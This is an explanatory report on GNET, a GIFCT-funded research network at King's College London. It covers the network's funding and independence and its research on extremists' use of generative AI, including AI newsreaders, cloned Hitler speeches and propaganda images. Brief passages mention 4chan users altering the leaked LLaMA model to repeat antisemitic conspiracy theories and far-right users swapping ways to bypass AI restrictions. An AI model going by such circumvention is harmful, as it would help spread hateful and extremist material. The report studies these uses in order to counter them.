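# The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET) and Extremist Use of Generative AI

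## What GNET is, who funds it and how independent it is

The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET) is an academic research network at King's College London that studies how terrorists and violent extremists use technology, and what technology companies can do about it. It began work in 2020 and is funded by the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit organisation that Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017 to cooperate against terrorist material on their services. GNET mostly publishes short articles by outside researchers, which it calls Insights, and since 2023 many of these have dealt with generative AI.

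Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video in response to a request. A large language model (LLM) is the kind that produces text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing until it can plausibly continue almost any passage. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs.

Violent extremism is harder to define, and governments disagree about which groups the term covers. It usually means using or promoting violence for an ideological cause. An older GNET statement of purpose limits the network's concern to violent extremist behaviour and excludes "'extremism' per se", so it does not cover radical opinions alone. GNET now also studies online communities that celebrate violence with little ideological cause behind it. At the network's 2026 conference, Hannah Rose of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, described this violence as driven by misanthropy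 and indifferent to ideology (summarised in GNET, 2026).

According to *What We Do*, GNET organises its research around a two-part question: how violent extremist behaviour and content online relate to harm offline, and how the measures against them affect freedom of expression, privacy and human rights.

### History and host

GNET is GIFCT's second academic network. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, led the first. GIFCT's *Global Research Network on Terrorism and Technology* lists the earlier network's 13 papers and mentions two international conferences. The papers covered topics such as terrorist fundraising on social media and the move of Britain First, a far-right group, from Facebook to the platform Gab. One was a guide for companies to official definitions and lists of terrorist groups. Judging by the titles, the paper closest to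 AI was about personalisation algorithms and extremist content.

The International Centre for the Study of Radicalisation (ICSR), a research centre at King's College London, then assembled a new consortium. Tech Against Terrorism (2020), an organisation that helps technology companies deal with terrorist content, announced in April 2020 that it had joined "in a 'specialist support' capacity". The formal launch followed in June, according to *Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET)* by the Program on Extremism at George Washington University. The core members besides ICSR were the Program on Extremism, the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF), the Centre of Excellence for National Security in Singapore and the Lowy Institute in Sydney. PRIF's *Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET)* lists six research fields, including the limits of algorithmic measures against extremism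 and how extremists move between platforms.

GNET initially ranked its members in tiers as specialist, core, auxiliary or associate. It later adopted a flat structure, in which partner institutions give advice and help to hold events while GNET deals directly with individual researchers. GNET's *Partners* attributes the change to wanting the best researchers "regardless of institutional affiliation". As a result, an Insight's author may have no standing connection with GNET.

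The Centre for Statecraft and National Security (CSNS) has run GNET since May 2025. According to ICSR's archived website, ICSR merged with the Centre for Grand Strategy that month to form CSNS, which is part of the Department of War Studies at King's, as ICSR was. Many descriptions of GNET, including its own page about its partners, still name ICSR as the host.

In May 2026 GNET absorbed the Extremism and Gaming Research Network. Founded in 2021, the gaming network has over 180 members and studies how extremists exploit video games and the social spaces around them. Speakers at the 2026 conference said the move was meant to safeguard it as a research community and give it firmer institutional support.

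### What GNET publishes

An Insight is between 1,500 and 2,000 words long. Under the rules in GNET's *Write for Us*, prospective authors submit a 200-word outline rather than a finished draft, and GNET pays £300 for each published piece. The article must be timely and examine actual groups, people or trends. GNET does not accept opinion pieces or text written by AI. Authors should also include possible solutions or practical recommendations for technology companies. An Insight is therefore closer to an analyst's briefing than to a journal article. It is quick and often first to cover a new development, but it usually rests on the handful of cases that one researcher or a small team could collect.

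GNET also publishes longer reports, including a series on how people enter extremist communities online. It holds webinars (five in 2025) and an annual conference in London. The sixth conference, in May 2026, had 685 registrations, in person and online, and was one half of a two-day event with GIFCT.

Because their work involves handling propaganda, members of the network agree to a pledge. Researchers sometimes need to put extremist material into the public domain, but under the pledge they should first weigh the benefit against the harm. They should also surround the material with analysis and avoid reproducing it in a way that spreads or glorifies it. The pledge has no list of forbidden items and relies on members' judgement. That judgement can be delicate in work on generative AI, since an article that explains too exactly how someone made a piece of propaganda could serve as instructions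 for others.

GNET named three research themes for 2026: "hard tech", chiefly 3D-printed weapons and drones; artificial intelligence, as used both by extremists and by people working to prevent extremism; and the subcultures of nihilistic violence. It still publishes widely on other subjects. In the first half of November 2026, it published Insights on jihadist memes in Indonesia, neo-Nazism among young Russians and the spread of anti-technology narratives that may lead to violence.

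### The money and the board

GIFCT spent $391,669 on GNET in 2025, or 17.1% of its programme spending, down from $489,000, or 21.5%, in 2024, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report*. The 2025 amount was about 12% of GIFCT's total expenses of $3,239,223. Support for GNET fell by about a fifth even though contributions to GIFCT rose from about $3.2 million to about $3.8 million and its total programme spending hardly changed. GIFCT spent about $109,000 more on direct support for its member companies.

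The number of Insights held up, at least in 2025. The larger drop had come earlier, after the 2023 total that GIFCT (2024) recorded.

| Year | Insights | Contributors | Countries | GIFCT spending on GNET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | over 150 | 185 | 37 | no separate figure |
| 2024 | over 120 | 111 | 24 | $489,000 |
| 2025 | 120 | 101 | 25 | $391,669 |

Authors' fees can account for only a small part of the cost, since 120 Insights at £300 each come to £36,000. The table reflects which researchers sent in proposals, which proposals GNET accepted and how many it could handle, so it also doesn't measure how active extremists were.

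GIFCT's Operating Board sets the organisation's direction and, according to the 2025 annual report, "provides GIFCT's operational budget". Meta, Microsoft and YouTube sit on the board as founders, and other members now elect up to two more companies. According to GIFCT's *Governance*, the elected seats for 2026 went to Discord, a chat service popular among gamers, and Twitch, a live-streaming service, while Meta holds the chair. When it announced the election, GIFCT (2025) said the wider board stemmed from a human rights assessment that had recommended looking beyond the four founders. Every seat still belongs to a technology company. Governments, civil society and international bodies sit on a separate Independent Advisory Committee, which gives advice but does not supply or control the money.

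For several years GIFCT only suggested contributions, based on each company's revenue. In 2025 it made membership dues compulsory. This should make both GIFCT and GNET less dependent on GIFCT's founding companies, although the new money comes from the same industry.

GIFCT's membership has changed too. X, formerly Twitter and one of the four founders, left in 2025. GIFCT says it did so to concentrate on its internal safety work. Seven companies joined in the same year, including TikTok, Roblox and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and the total reached 39. Anthropic's membership bears directly on GNET's work on AI because a leading developer of large language models now belongs to the body that pays for research into their misuse.

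### How independent is it?

The concern about GNET's independence is that it publishes work on the misuse of commercial services, and the companies that own many of those services pay for GNET through GIFCT. A funder in this position can influence research without editing it, by deciding how much to spend and by asking for some kinds of work and not others.

GIFCT does ask GNET for particular work, such as threat intelligence in 2024 that only member companies could see. In 2025 GNET prepared six regional calendars of dates that matter to extremists and a guide to the language and imagery of one violent online subculture. People who write for GNET also brief companies on particular subjects and comment on policies the companies are still developing. There is a sensible reason to keep some of this private, since a guide to extremist code words could help extremists as well as moderators. But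 outsiders cannot check the quality of the private work or compare it with what GNET publishes.

The two organisations also appear closely linked in public. GIFCT's executive director, Naureen Chowdhury Fink, opened the 2026 conference, and another senior GIFCT official chaired its first panel. Some Insights carry a notice that they come out of a GIFCT working group. In *A View from the CT Foxhole*, a 2026 interview by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, Fink called GNET "a key part of our offering to our members". A university department would not normally describe its research as part of a membership package. The rule that Insights should offer solutions or advice to companies probably favours remedies that a company can adopt by itself over those that would need a new law or a different business model.

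But King's College London, not GIFCT, runs the network. Contributors sign their articles, most have careers elsewhere, and few academics would risk their reputation for £300. GNET also states that its partner institutions receive no technology-industry money through the project, apart from the costs of events they host on its behalf. This assurance does not cover GNET itself, which depends on GIFCT's money, and GNET adds that partners may hold research contracts with companies outside the network.

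GNET's published work is a better test, and it does cover misuse of products made by its funder's members. In December 2025 GNET ran an Insight on how Islamic State supporters raise money through Instagram, which belongs to Meta, a GIFCT board member. Two months earlier it had published one on hate and extremist content on Roblox, as part of a GIFCT working group and in the same year that Roblox joined GIFCT. Another Insight covers the misuse of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

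These examples are some evidence of GNET's independence, but weaker than they first appear. The articles blame extremists and present the company as the victim of abuse it would want to know about, which is the kind of research GIFCT pays for. An article arguing that a company on GIFCT's board had made the abuse worse, for instance by cutting its safety staff or releasing a product too early, would be stronger evidence.

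Other criticisms of GIFCT are sometimes confused with questions about GNET. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, objected to GIFCT's hash-sharing database, through which companies exchange digital fingerprints of terrorist material. It argued that one company's mistake could spread to many platforms and erase evidence of war crimes, and that reliance on official terrorist lists put the burden of errors on Muslim and Arab communities. It also complained that an industry board held the real power. Statewatch's *The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism* (2020) repeated similar criticism from the magazine *Slate*, which found GIFCT's decisions opaque and noted that researchers had no access to the database.

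GIFCT has answered part of this criticism by widening its criteria beyond the United Nations sanctions list, and Fink points to its annual transparency reports. The objection to an industry board still holds, even though two members are elected. But EFF and Statewatch were writing about the removal of speech, not GNET's research. The concern about GNET comes from who funds and governs it, and would remain even if nobody at GIFCT had ever asked for a change to an article.

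### GNET and similar organisations

GNET is one of several bodies that work on extremism online. It is unusual in combining a university host, a single industry-funded backer and a steady flow of short commissioned articles from people who mostly work elsewhere. Tech Against Terrorism, which calls itself a public-private partnership, works directly with companies, especially smaller ones. It helps them write policies and has developed a platform for analysing terrorist content. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue does research and policy work with its own staff. VOX-Pol, like GNET, is a network of academic researchers.

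The organisations also overlap. Tech Against Terrorism supports GNET and offered in 2020 to help write its principles for handling terrorist content. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue wrote *Beyond Extremism*, a paper on nihilistic violence that came out of a GIFCT working group. GNET's website presents the paper as GNET's own latest report. When two of these bodies agree on a trend, it is worth checking whether the same people did the work.

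### Do companies use the research?

GIFCT counts 65 Insights in 2025, a little over half the total, that described attempts to exploit the services of its members, covering 18 of the 39 member companies. GNET's researchers also flagged 48 accounts or pieces of content to members as likely breaches of their rules. GIFCT counts a similar number of Insights for 2024, 62, and says it passed these on to the platforms concerned. It also reports that one publication was used as evidence in a court case that year and another attracted attention on an Islamist extremist forum.

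The figures show that the research reaches companies, but they don't measure what companies do with it. A company may have removed all 48 items or none of them, it may have known about some already, and a few may have broken no rule. The figures also don't show how many of the 65 Insights led to a new policy or a changed product. Both numbers are small next to the roughly 123,500 fingerprints that GIFCT's members added to the shared database in the same year. That comparison is a little unfair, because a good article can alert a moderation team to a whole tactic rather than a single file, but nobody has measured how often this happens. GIFCT's members praise the research in GIFCT's own annual report, where Dropbox lists GNET's resources among the benefits of membership. But speakers at GNET's 2026 conference were still calling for an effective way to bring findings to industry leaders and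 turn them into action.

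## 2020 to 2023: from AI as a detection tool to forecasts of misuse

In September 2020, three months after its formal launch, GNET published *Artificial Intelligence and Countering Violent Extremism* by Marie Schröter, a research fellow working on new technologies. Schröter (2020) wanted to help decision-makers tell AI's real possibilities from hype. She interviewed researchers, policymakers and company representatives, and warned that intelligence services and companies kept much of their machine learning work to themselves. Writing before ChatGPT's release, she treated AI mainly as a way to find extremist material or steer people away from it.

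The full report, which GNET also published in German as *Künstliche Intelligenz und Terrorabwehr* (2020), presents search engines, recommendation systems and software that processes language as the most promising tools. Search engines could rank moderate material above extremist material, which would make extremist material harder to find but would not stop a determined user. Recommendation systems often suggest more of whatever a person has just watched, but could instead suggest opposing views or details of prevention projects. Companies had little commercial reason to moderate posts in small languages, but machine translation could put those posts into a language that trained moderators could read.

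Schröter also thought language software might pick out threats on sites that barely moderate. The men who attacked mosques in Christchurch, a synagogue in Poway and a shop in El Paso in 2019 had all posted on the message board 8chan beforehand. Their posts differed from the usual abuse there. They referred to earlier attacks, linked to a manifesto or livestream and mentioned that the writer might die. She called for more research, which is needed because three cases are too few to establish how often such software would be wrong.

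Schröter was more doubtful about moderation on the large platforms. Facebook reported that its software caught 98% of harmful content and users reported the other 2%, but that figure leaves out content nobody noticed. Before the Easter Sunday bombings in Sri Lanka in 2019, Facebook's software missed hate speech in local slang, and the company failed to deal with it even after repeated reports. Facebook blamed a shortage of training data for its failure to spot the Christchurch livestream. In another test she cites, researchers at a NATO centre in Riga paid €300 for about 54,000 fake comments, likes, views and followers, and four-fifths were still online four weeks later.

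She argued that an all-seeing AI that would raise the alarm when someone radicalised was science fiction. Radicalisation and terrorism, she wrote, are too rare and varied to supply enough training data, and the system would need to watch a whole society in a way no liberal democracy should accept. She also expected deepfakes (synthetic media that show real people doing or saying things they did not) to spread more slowly because of the skill they required. That expectation was reasonable in 2020 but held for less than three years.

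### How automated detection works

Tech Against Terrorism Europe explains that much effort has gone into automated tools because no company can manually inspect everything its users post. The two main methods are hashing, which identifies known material, and classification, which is used to assess material that may be new.

When a moderator at a member company finds an image such as propaganda, software reduces it to its broad visual pattern and turns that pattern into a string of numbers called a perceptual hash. Nobody can rebuild the image from the hash. If the image meets GIFCT's criteria, the company adds the hash to the shared database, without any information about the user. When someone uploads an image to another member's service, that member's software hashes it and compares the result with the database. Similar images have similar hashes, so a slightly cropped or recoloured copy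 can still match. If there is a match, the second company reviews the image and applies its own rules rather than deleting it automatically.

At the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes of about 408,000 distinct items, according to GIFCT. About 329,000 of the items were images, 79,000 were videos and 200 were texts. That is about six hashes per item, presumably because so many altered copies circulate. Nearly 120,000 hashes are labelled as relating to a single killing in Udaipur, India, which the attackers filmed in 2022. Members had given feedback on only about 2% of all hashes. Most of that feedback agreed with the labels, but it is weak evidence that the rest are accurate.

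A classifier can detect extremist posts without an earlier copy to match them against. People first label a large number of posts as extremist or harmless, and the software adjusts itself until its answers agree with theirs as often as possible. It then scores each new post. The company sets a threshold and either sends posts that score above it to a moderator or removes them automatically. A lower threshold catches more extremist posts but also flags more news reports, jokes and posts condemning an attack.

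Even a good classifier can be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 out of 1,000,000 posts are extremist, and that a classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 950 extremist posts and 9,990 others.

| | Posts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Extremist | 1,000 | 950 |
| Not extremist | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,940 |

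Only 950 of the 10,940 flags are right, or just under 9%. If the company cut the share of non-extremist posts it wrongly flags to 0.1% without missing any more extremist posts, about half of its flags would still be wrong.

The same arithmetic supports Schröter's objection to predicting who will turn violent. If 10 people in a million were planning an attack, this classifier would find nine or ten of them and wrongly flag about 10,000 others. Large language models have since weakened her point about training data, because they can perform a new task with few labelled examples. They can also make fewer mistakes, but when people planning attacks are this rare, even a very low error rate produces mostly false alarms.

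### Generated material and newer work on moderation

Hashing cannot detect a newly generated image because the database contains no earlier copy to match. Once a moderator has found and hashed the image, its copies can be matched like those of any other image. The difficulty arises when a propagandist makes a thousand different images instead of copying one.

Tech Against Terrorism warns in *Terrorist Use of Generative AI* that extremists could turn one image into thousands of variants, or rework old propaganda until it no longer matched the original. Its director, Adam Hadley, told *WIRED* in November 2023 that manipulation on a large scale "could well destroy hash-sharing as a solution". GIFCT's members were still adding to its hash-sharing database in 2025, but the database's growth does not show how much generated material gets past it.

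Tech Against Terrorism also wants platforms to use generative AI for moderation, especially platforms that cannot afford their own systems. A language model could classify a post by its meaning, even if the post does not resemble a known file. Schröter hoped for something similar from the much weaker language software available at the time.

GNET has continued to publish on AI as a countermeasure, though the subject has lost the central place it had in 2020. By May 2026 Hugo Champion (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Disengagement, and Terrorism Prevention*, could write that people often see AI as a weapon for terrorists and rarely as a tool against them. Champion looked at two companies that sell AI products meant to combat radicalisation. GNET's *Harnessing AI for Online P/CVE Efforts* (2025) covers tools for detecting and disrupting extremist activity, and the practical and ethical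 problems they bring. (P/CVE stands for preventing and countering violent extremism.)

Kevin Marc Blasiak's *The Exploration of Dialogue-Based AI Interventions in P/CVE* (2026) considers using AI to talk to people at risk rather than to remove posts, because prevention workers struggle to reach those who radicalise online and rarely attend offline programmes. Such a system would have a version of the classifier's problem, since somebody would first have to decide whom it should talk to.

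Two GNET Insights from late 2026 describe gaps that a more accurate text classifier would not close. One, from October, covers the use of QR codes by Islamic State's Khorasan branch and the limits of monitoring text. A QR code is an image, so a filter that reads only text misses the address inside it. The other, from November, covers signals in Indonesia that look harmless on any one platform but not when combined across several.

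### The forecasts of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and within a few months GNET was publishing articles on how extremists might use such tools. In *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, Daniel Siegel and Mary Bennett (2023) predicted that generative AI would let extremist groups make more and better propaganda with less effort. They expected video games, short social media clips and music to benefit most, because these engage audiences more than magazines or filmed speeches do.

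Siegel and Bennett's evidence consisted largely of samples they had generated themselves. They used ChatGPT to write game plots with Islamic State and far-right themes, a script for an imaginary Syrian militia and the lyrics of a punk song aimed at skinheads, and they made the album cover with an image generator. ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney returned error messages when asked for Nazi content. This was a reasonable way to test what the tools could produce in early 2023, but it could not show how extremists were using them. Siegel and Bennett nevertheless concluded that the new tools were "much more effective for radicalisation, recruitment, and retention" than older propaganda. That conclusion was a guess, because they had not tested the samples on an audience.

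In June 2023, *‘RedPilled AI’* (Siegel, 2023) reported actual misuse of generative AI by users of 4chan, an anonymous message board with a large far-right following. Meta had released LLaMA, a large language model, to approved researchers in February, and a week later someone posted a download link on 4chan. The leak in effect made LLaMA an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, run and alter. Siegel reported that within two weeks 4chan users had found ways to change its behaviour, and they posted screenshots of it repeating antisemitic conspiracy theories. Some also used Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, to create racist and political caricatures, and others made chatbots that wrote violent sexual stories.

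The screenshots are good evidence that people were making such chatbots, but they don't show how many people kept using them after collecting a few offensive replies, or whether anyone's views changed. Siegel feared that the bots would reinforce prejudice and make violence seem normal. He also predicted that later versions would exploit users' fears and frustrations, pose as real people in forums and become as hard to control as pirated films.

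Siegel was mistaken in one of his reasons, that a model becomes better at producing what users want the more they use it, which he called reinforcement learning. A downloaded model does not change when someone chats with it and improves only if someone trains it again.

The third Insight, *‘Deepfake Doomsday’* (Siegel and Bilva Chandra, August 2023), examined a campaign that was already running, in which hundreds of fake accounts promoted Muhammad Qasim, a man from Lahore who says he receives divine dreams. The accounts presented him as the Mahdi, the messianic figure whose arrival many Muslims associate with the end of the world. Their videos combined AI-generated images with imitated voices of well-known Islamic scholars and of Barack Obama. One video, also described in VOA's *A Network of Islamists Uses AI to Target Muslims*, altered a real interview so that Elon Musk appeared to be discussing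 Qasim.

The early imitations were poor, but quality may not have mattered much. When the scholar Mufti Menk publicly denied endorsing Qasim, dozens more videos appeared disputing his denial, and the campaign got more attention. Later videos mixed genuine and synthetic speech, which made the false parts harder to notice.

The network's three main hashtags had more than 540 million views on TikTok, but anyone can use a hashtag, one person can account for many views, and not every video need contain AI material. Siegel and Chandra acknowledged that they could not easily measure any effect on beliefs. They also did not establish who ran the accounts or link the campaign to a particular act of violence, so the case only partly fits GNET's usual subject.

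They recommended that platforms hash harmful AI-generated material and share the hashes. Hash-sharing suits this network quite well because the network reused the same videos and graphics across several platforms. It is less clear that the material belongs in GIFCT's database, which is meant for severe terrorist and violent extremist content. A video about the Mahdi may be an ordinary expression of faith, and the network broke the platforms' rules by using fake accounts to spread false claims.

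### What extremists were doing in 2023

Researchers at the International Institute for Counter-Terrorism in Israel monitored far-right boards and publications between April and July 2023. In a GNET Insight in January 2024, they reported four themes in users' posts about AI: complaints that it was biased against the right, antisemitic conspiracy theories involving it, ways to bypass its restrictions, and possible malicious uses. So much of the discussion was complaint about AI, though Siegel was warning at the time that it was a new weapon.

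Tech Against Terrorism's *Early Terrorist Adoption of Generative AI* reported that the organisation had archived over 5,000 AI-generated items from terrorist and violent extremist spaces by November 2023. The organisation found both violent Islamist and neo-Nazi users, and judged that they were experimenting, chiefly to speed up existing work. David Wells's study for the Middle East Institute also found relatively few signs of exploitation so far.

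The archive's five thousand items are enough to show that extremists were using generative AI, but not to establish AI's share of extremist propaganda. Tech Against Terrorism called the archive a fraction of "this kind of material" online, which could mean AI-made extremist content or extremist content in general. It later said the archive held over 20,000 items and called this a small portion of what was probably on messaging apps. The increase may reflect more searching as well as more production.

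### Which forecasts came true

The prediction about music has held up best. A later GNET Insight studied users of 4chan's politics board who made hateful songs with the commercial generators Suno and Udio and spread them. After the Southport stabbings in England in 2024, people used Suno to make xenophobic songs. CREST's *Technology evolves the tactics* reports that one of them urged listeners to "hunt them down". These songs were close to those Siegel and Bennett had described a year and a half earlier, except that the vocals were now synthetic too.

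Deepfakes also began to appear regularly after attacks. After the shooting at Bondi in Sydney in December 2025, GNET reported AI-made images that presented the attack as staged and AI-made videos of officials giving false information. This confirms the warning about deepfakes, although people who are not extremists also make and share them.

The broader claim that AI would increase the quantity of propaganda also looks right. In December 2025, a GNET Insight said that AI-made propaganda existed "on an ever-growing scale". Yet *Malicious Use of AI and the Race to Respond* (Blasiak, 2025) still described most extremist uses of AI as exploratory, though it listed translated manifestos, propaganda images and attempts to disguise content from moderators. The 2023 forecasts also tended to assume that more propaganda would bring more recruits, which does not necessarily follow.

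Siegel's forecast about chatbots had much less evidence to support it by then. The same December 2025 Insight from GNET described a bot built to draw users into extremism as a future risk, two and a half years after Siegel had found the first crude attempts on 4chan.

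## Since 2024: AI-made images, news bulletins, translations and cloned voices

In early 2024 GNET contributors began collecting actual examples of AI propaganda. Most of the jihadist examples came from sympathisers. Islamic State has official media outlets, but its supporters produce a great deal more. A supporter's experiment is poor evidence of what the organisation itself can do or has approved.

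### Jihadist images and songs

In December 2023 a spokesman for the military wing of Hamas claimed that Israeli soldiers wore nappies. AI-made pictures of soldiers in nappies spread on TikTok, YouTube and X with the hashtag #IsraeliDiaperForce, along with cloned voices of Israeli commanders who seemed to confirm the claim. In *AI Jihad*, Siegel (2024) noted that an Iranian commander had said much the same about American troops in 2017 but reached few people. He thought the 2023 claim spread further because AI images turned it into an easy joke. The war in Gaza may explain its wider reach just as well, since far more people were paying attention. Siegel also attributed the campaign to Hamas, but his evidence connects Hamas only to the spokesman's remark.

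Siegel's other case was a set of TikTok videos in which SpongeBob SquarePants, other cartoon characters and YouTubers such as MrBeast appeared to sing battle nasheeds, which are unaccompanied Islamic songs. Sympathisers of al-Qaeda and Islamic State had made the videos with voice clones, and some had hundreds of thousands of views. Siegel feared that young people would follow the accounts for the characters and then come across more extreme material. He called the article preliminary and did not trace what any viewer watched next.

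Siegel concluded that labels and watermarks, which identify a file as AI-made, would do little against such campaigns, because people already know that SpongeBob did not record a battle song. This is a good argument about obvious fakes, but some AI propaganda depends on being mistaken for the real thing. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) found three fictitious female "influencers" sharing far-right messages in Germany. According to ISD's *Generative AI and the German Far Right* (2025), their pictures were AI-made, and the accounts presented them as real women to build a bond with followers. A clear label would have undermined that pretence. But only 4% of the AI-generated posts in ISD's study carried one, and the platforms had neither removed nor labelled any of the posts ISD reported a month after it reported them.

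One person can also make a lot of this material. *AI Caliphate* (Criezis, 2024) collected 286 images made or enhanced with AI from pro-Islamic State accounts on four platforms, 215 of them from a single account. The group's flag appeared in 45% of the images, and the most common style was cartoon or anime, but Criezis acknowledged that the one account skews the percentages. Some of the other accounts' images were not explicitly pro-Islamic State. The collection is therefore better evidence of how much a dedicated supporter can produce by combining AI with drawing and photo editing than of what supporters generally post. That supporter also posted altered copies on Instagram and clear ones on Pinterest and Pixiv, an art site, so a moderator checking only Instagram would have seen the milder version.

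### The AI newsreaders

Gunmen attacked the Crocus City Hall concert venue in Moscow on 22 March 2024, and Islamic State claimed responsibility. Four days later, a supporter posted a video about the attack to the group's server on Rocket.Chat, a messaging platform. An AI-generated newsreader in military uniform read the official claims in Arabic. Borgonovo (2024), in *AI-Powered Jihadist News Broadcasts*, counted five such bulletins by 1 May, all from the same user, who soon added his own logo.

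The bulletins looked professional, but their maker had been careless or short of material. The text came from official outlets, while some of the pictures were years old. A picture from Mozambique followed a report of an operation in Nigeria, and the maker had cropped out some captions that would have revealed the mismatch. Other users were mostly enthusiastic, and one asked for an English version.

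In May 2024, similar bulletins in Pashto appeared under the name "Khurasan TV". They reported attacks by Islamic State Khorasan Province (ISKP), the group's branch in Afghanistan and the surrounding region, beginning with one in Bamiyan that killed three Spanish tourists. GNET's authors often credit these bulletins to ISKP itself. In *Automated Recruitment*, Minniti (2025) wrote that ISKP released the Bamiyan video through official channels, including its media arm, al-Azaim.

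Afghan Witness, a monitoring project, gives a different account in *ISKP*. It found at least eight videos by a group that seemed to act independently and had not publicly worked with al-Azaim. The videos had barely circulated in ISKP's propaganda channels. ICSVE, a research centre on violent extremism, also attributes the first video to a supporter. Some doubt remains because Afghan Witness could not access the invitation-only channel where the videos first appeared, but its account is better supported than Minniti's. Minniti is also inconsistent about the Moscow bulletins, which his timeline credits to a supporter and his main text to ISKP.

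### A religious dispute

Some Islamic State supporters objected that the newsreaders were *haram*, or religiously forbidden. One objection was that the videos depicted and animated human beings, and Afghan Witness points to a major collection of the Prophet's sayings that prohibits making images of living things. Another was that developers had trained the synthetic voices on recordings of unbelievers, who should not be reading Islamic State's news. The maker of the Rocket.Chat bulletins blurred his presenter's face. Some users said this was not enough and suggested he use his own voice over an animated flag, but he kept posting AI newscasts.

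Criezis had seen a similar argument on Instagram, where people who posted AI images answered critics by saying the images were permissible as long as they showed no faces. The most productive account later posted mostly flags, possibly because of the criticism. But the objections were inconsistent. ICSVE found none to the first Khurasan TV video, even though its presenter's face was fully visible. The dispute probably slowed some supporters but did not settle the matter. By 2026, some jihadist groups were calling AI use "an obligation" while asking supporters to use it responsibly, according to ISD's *Generation ‘Slop Jihad’* (2026).

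Afghan Witness expected the newscasts to be a passing trend among younger supporters. The last Khurasan TV video it found dated from 6 June 2024.

### Translation and dead leaders

Translation is a less striking use of AI but could prove more useful to Islamic State, which publishes its weekly newspaper, al-Naba, in Arabic. A supporters' outlet had already made more than 70 videos of a man reading the newspaper's editorials aloud. In May 2025 a user of the same Rocket.Chat server shared one with English subtitles made with Whisper, OpenAI's free speech-recognition model. Bolpagni (2025) presented this in *AI-powered Translation* as a possible new frontier for the group's propaganda.

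The evidence is one video and one reply praising the translation. The chat room had over 10,800 members, but not all of them necessarily watched the video. Bolpagni also observed that platforms remove Arabic propaganda less readily than English propaganda, so a translated video could reach more people but be removed sooner.

Supporters have since used AI to make videos of dead leaders. 404 Media's *The Islamic State Is Using AI to Resurrect Dead Leaders* (2026) reported this from an ISD study and said the group's strategy was working because platforms had cut back on moderation. The headline may overstate the organisation's own role, since ISD's *Coordinating Through Chaos* (2026) describes supporter outlets, groups and influencers as a sizable part of Islamic State's presence online.

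### White supremacists' images and opinions

Far-right users started making AI images early and mostly used them to rework old material. In February 2024, a GNET Insight found that the most popular meme formats in its collection were Pepe the Frog and Moon Man, both long familiar in far-right communities. A month later, GNET reported on a 4chan conspiracy theory that Jews and a global elite had developed generative AI as a propaganda machine.

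In *AI or Aryan Ideals?*, Dean (2025) examined how common such uses and opinions were in posts from 38 public white supremacist Telegram channels up to April 2024. A keyword search found 650 posts about AI, and a manual check of posts containing only images, video or sound raised the total to 850. Some posts contained more than one use or opinion, so he counted 1,077 instances.

| What the posts did | Instances | Share |
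|---|---|---|
| Used AI for propaganda or other purposes | 447 | 42% |
| Expressed pessimism about AI | 375 | 35% |
| Shared techniques and tools | 121 | 11% |
| Expressed optimism about AI | 91 | 8% |
| Passed on news about AI | 43 | 4% |

Half of the 447 uses were propaganda images, mainly racist memes and heroic pictures of SS soldiers or mythical Aryan warriors. Only 34 were attempts to deceive people with fake media, and these varied widely in quality. Another 68 were what Dean calls baiting and tricking, in which users provoked an AI tool into an answer they could exploit. For example, they would ask an image generator for a traditional Viking family and receive a picture of a Black family, a result of the company's effort to make its product less biased. They would then post the picture as proof that AI was anti-white.

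In the second part of the study, on opinions about AI, Dean found that pessimism outweighed optimism by about four to one. More than half of the pessimistic instances concerned a threat to humanity in general, such as mass surveillance, and 114 concerned a threat to white people or the movement. The pessimists were on channels that also used AI for propaganda. Dean explains this apparent contradiction by saying that they distrusted AI when governments and large companies used it, but not when they used it themselves.

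Dean's study is among the most systematic that GNET has published on the subject, but he included only channels where he had already found posts about AI. His percentages therefore describe what such channels do with AI and cannot show how much white supremacist propaganda is AI-made. Keyword searches also find complaints about ChatGPT more easily than unlabelled AI images, so despite his manual check, the table may overstate how much these channels talk about AI relative to how much they use it.

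### Hitler's cloned voice

In Dean's sample, AI audio and video consisted largely of translated or restored speeches by Hitler. A late 2025 GNET Insight by Daria Alexe examines how these speeches spread on larger platforms. Neo-Nazi users clone Hitler's voice from archive recordings so that he seems to speak English with his original rhythm and tone. They combine short extracts with popular music and a faint silhouette or another vague image, usually without swastikas. The practice grew out of imitations that 4chan users made in January 2023, within days of ElevenLabs releasing a test version of its voice-cloning service, in which the voices of public figures read from *Mein Kampf*. ElevenLabs added consent checks and account monitoring, which Alexe says were not enough.

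Alexe, citing ISD, writes that the AI-generated videos had over fifty million views. But the total in ISD's *Content glorifying Hitler surges online amid growing historical revisionism* (2024) also includes posts without AI audio. It covers posts in 2024 that glorified Hitler, questioned facts about his intentions or included English versions of his speeches. ISD says that most of the audio was AI translations. It gives separate view counts for about ten AI-voiced videos, which add up to roughly 20 million, so the true figure for AI speeches is probably between the two totals.

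The platforms responded differently. ISD tried four search terms likely to lead to pro-Hitler material. TikTok blocked three and directed users to educational pages about the Holocaust. It also removed all the AI speech videos that ISD identified. Instagram showed warnings for two terms. YouTube and X showed none, though YouTube's results were mostly news or condemnation of Hitler. After one of ISD's monitoring accounts opened or bookmarked several pro-Nazi posts on X, 10 of the first 19 posts X recommended to it featured Hitler, praised Nazis or were plainly antisemitic.

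A year later Alexe found much the same pattern. YouTube removed videos after people reported them, while X still carried a speech with nearly eight million views. Alexe judged TikTok most favourably, although users had reposted a video that the platform had taken down, and X most harshly. TikTok had just joined GIFCT and X had just left, but ISD had ranked the two in the same order before either change, which is evidence against favouritism.

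The speeches also give some support to Siegel's doubts about labels. One YouTube video had an educational disclaimer, but over half of its comments seemed to praise the speech. Viewers presumably knew that Hitler had not given it in English.

### The viral videos of 2026

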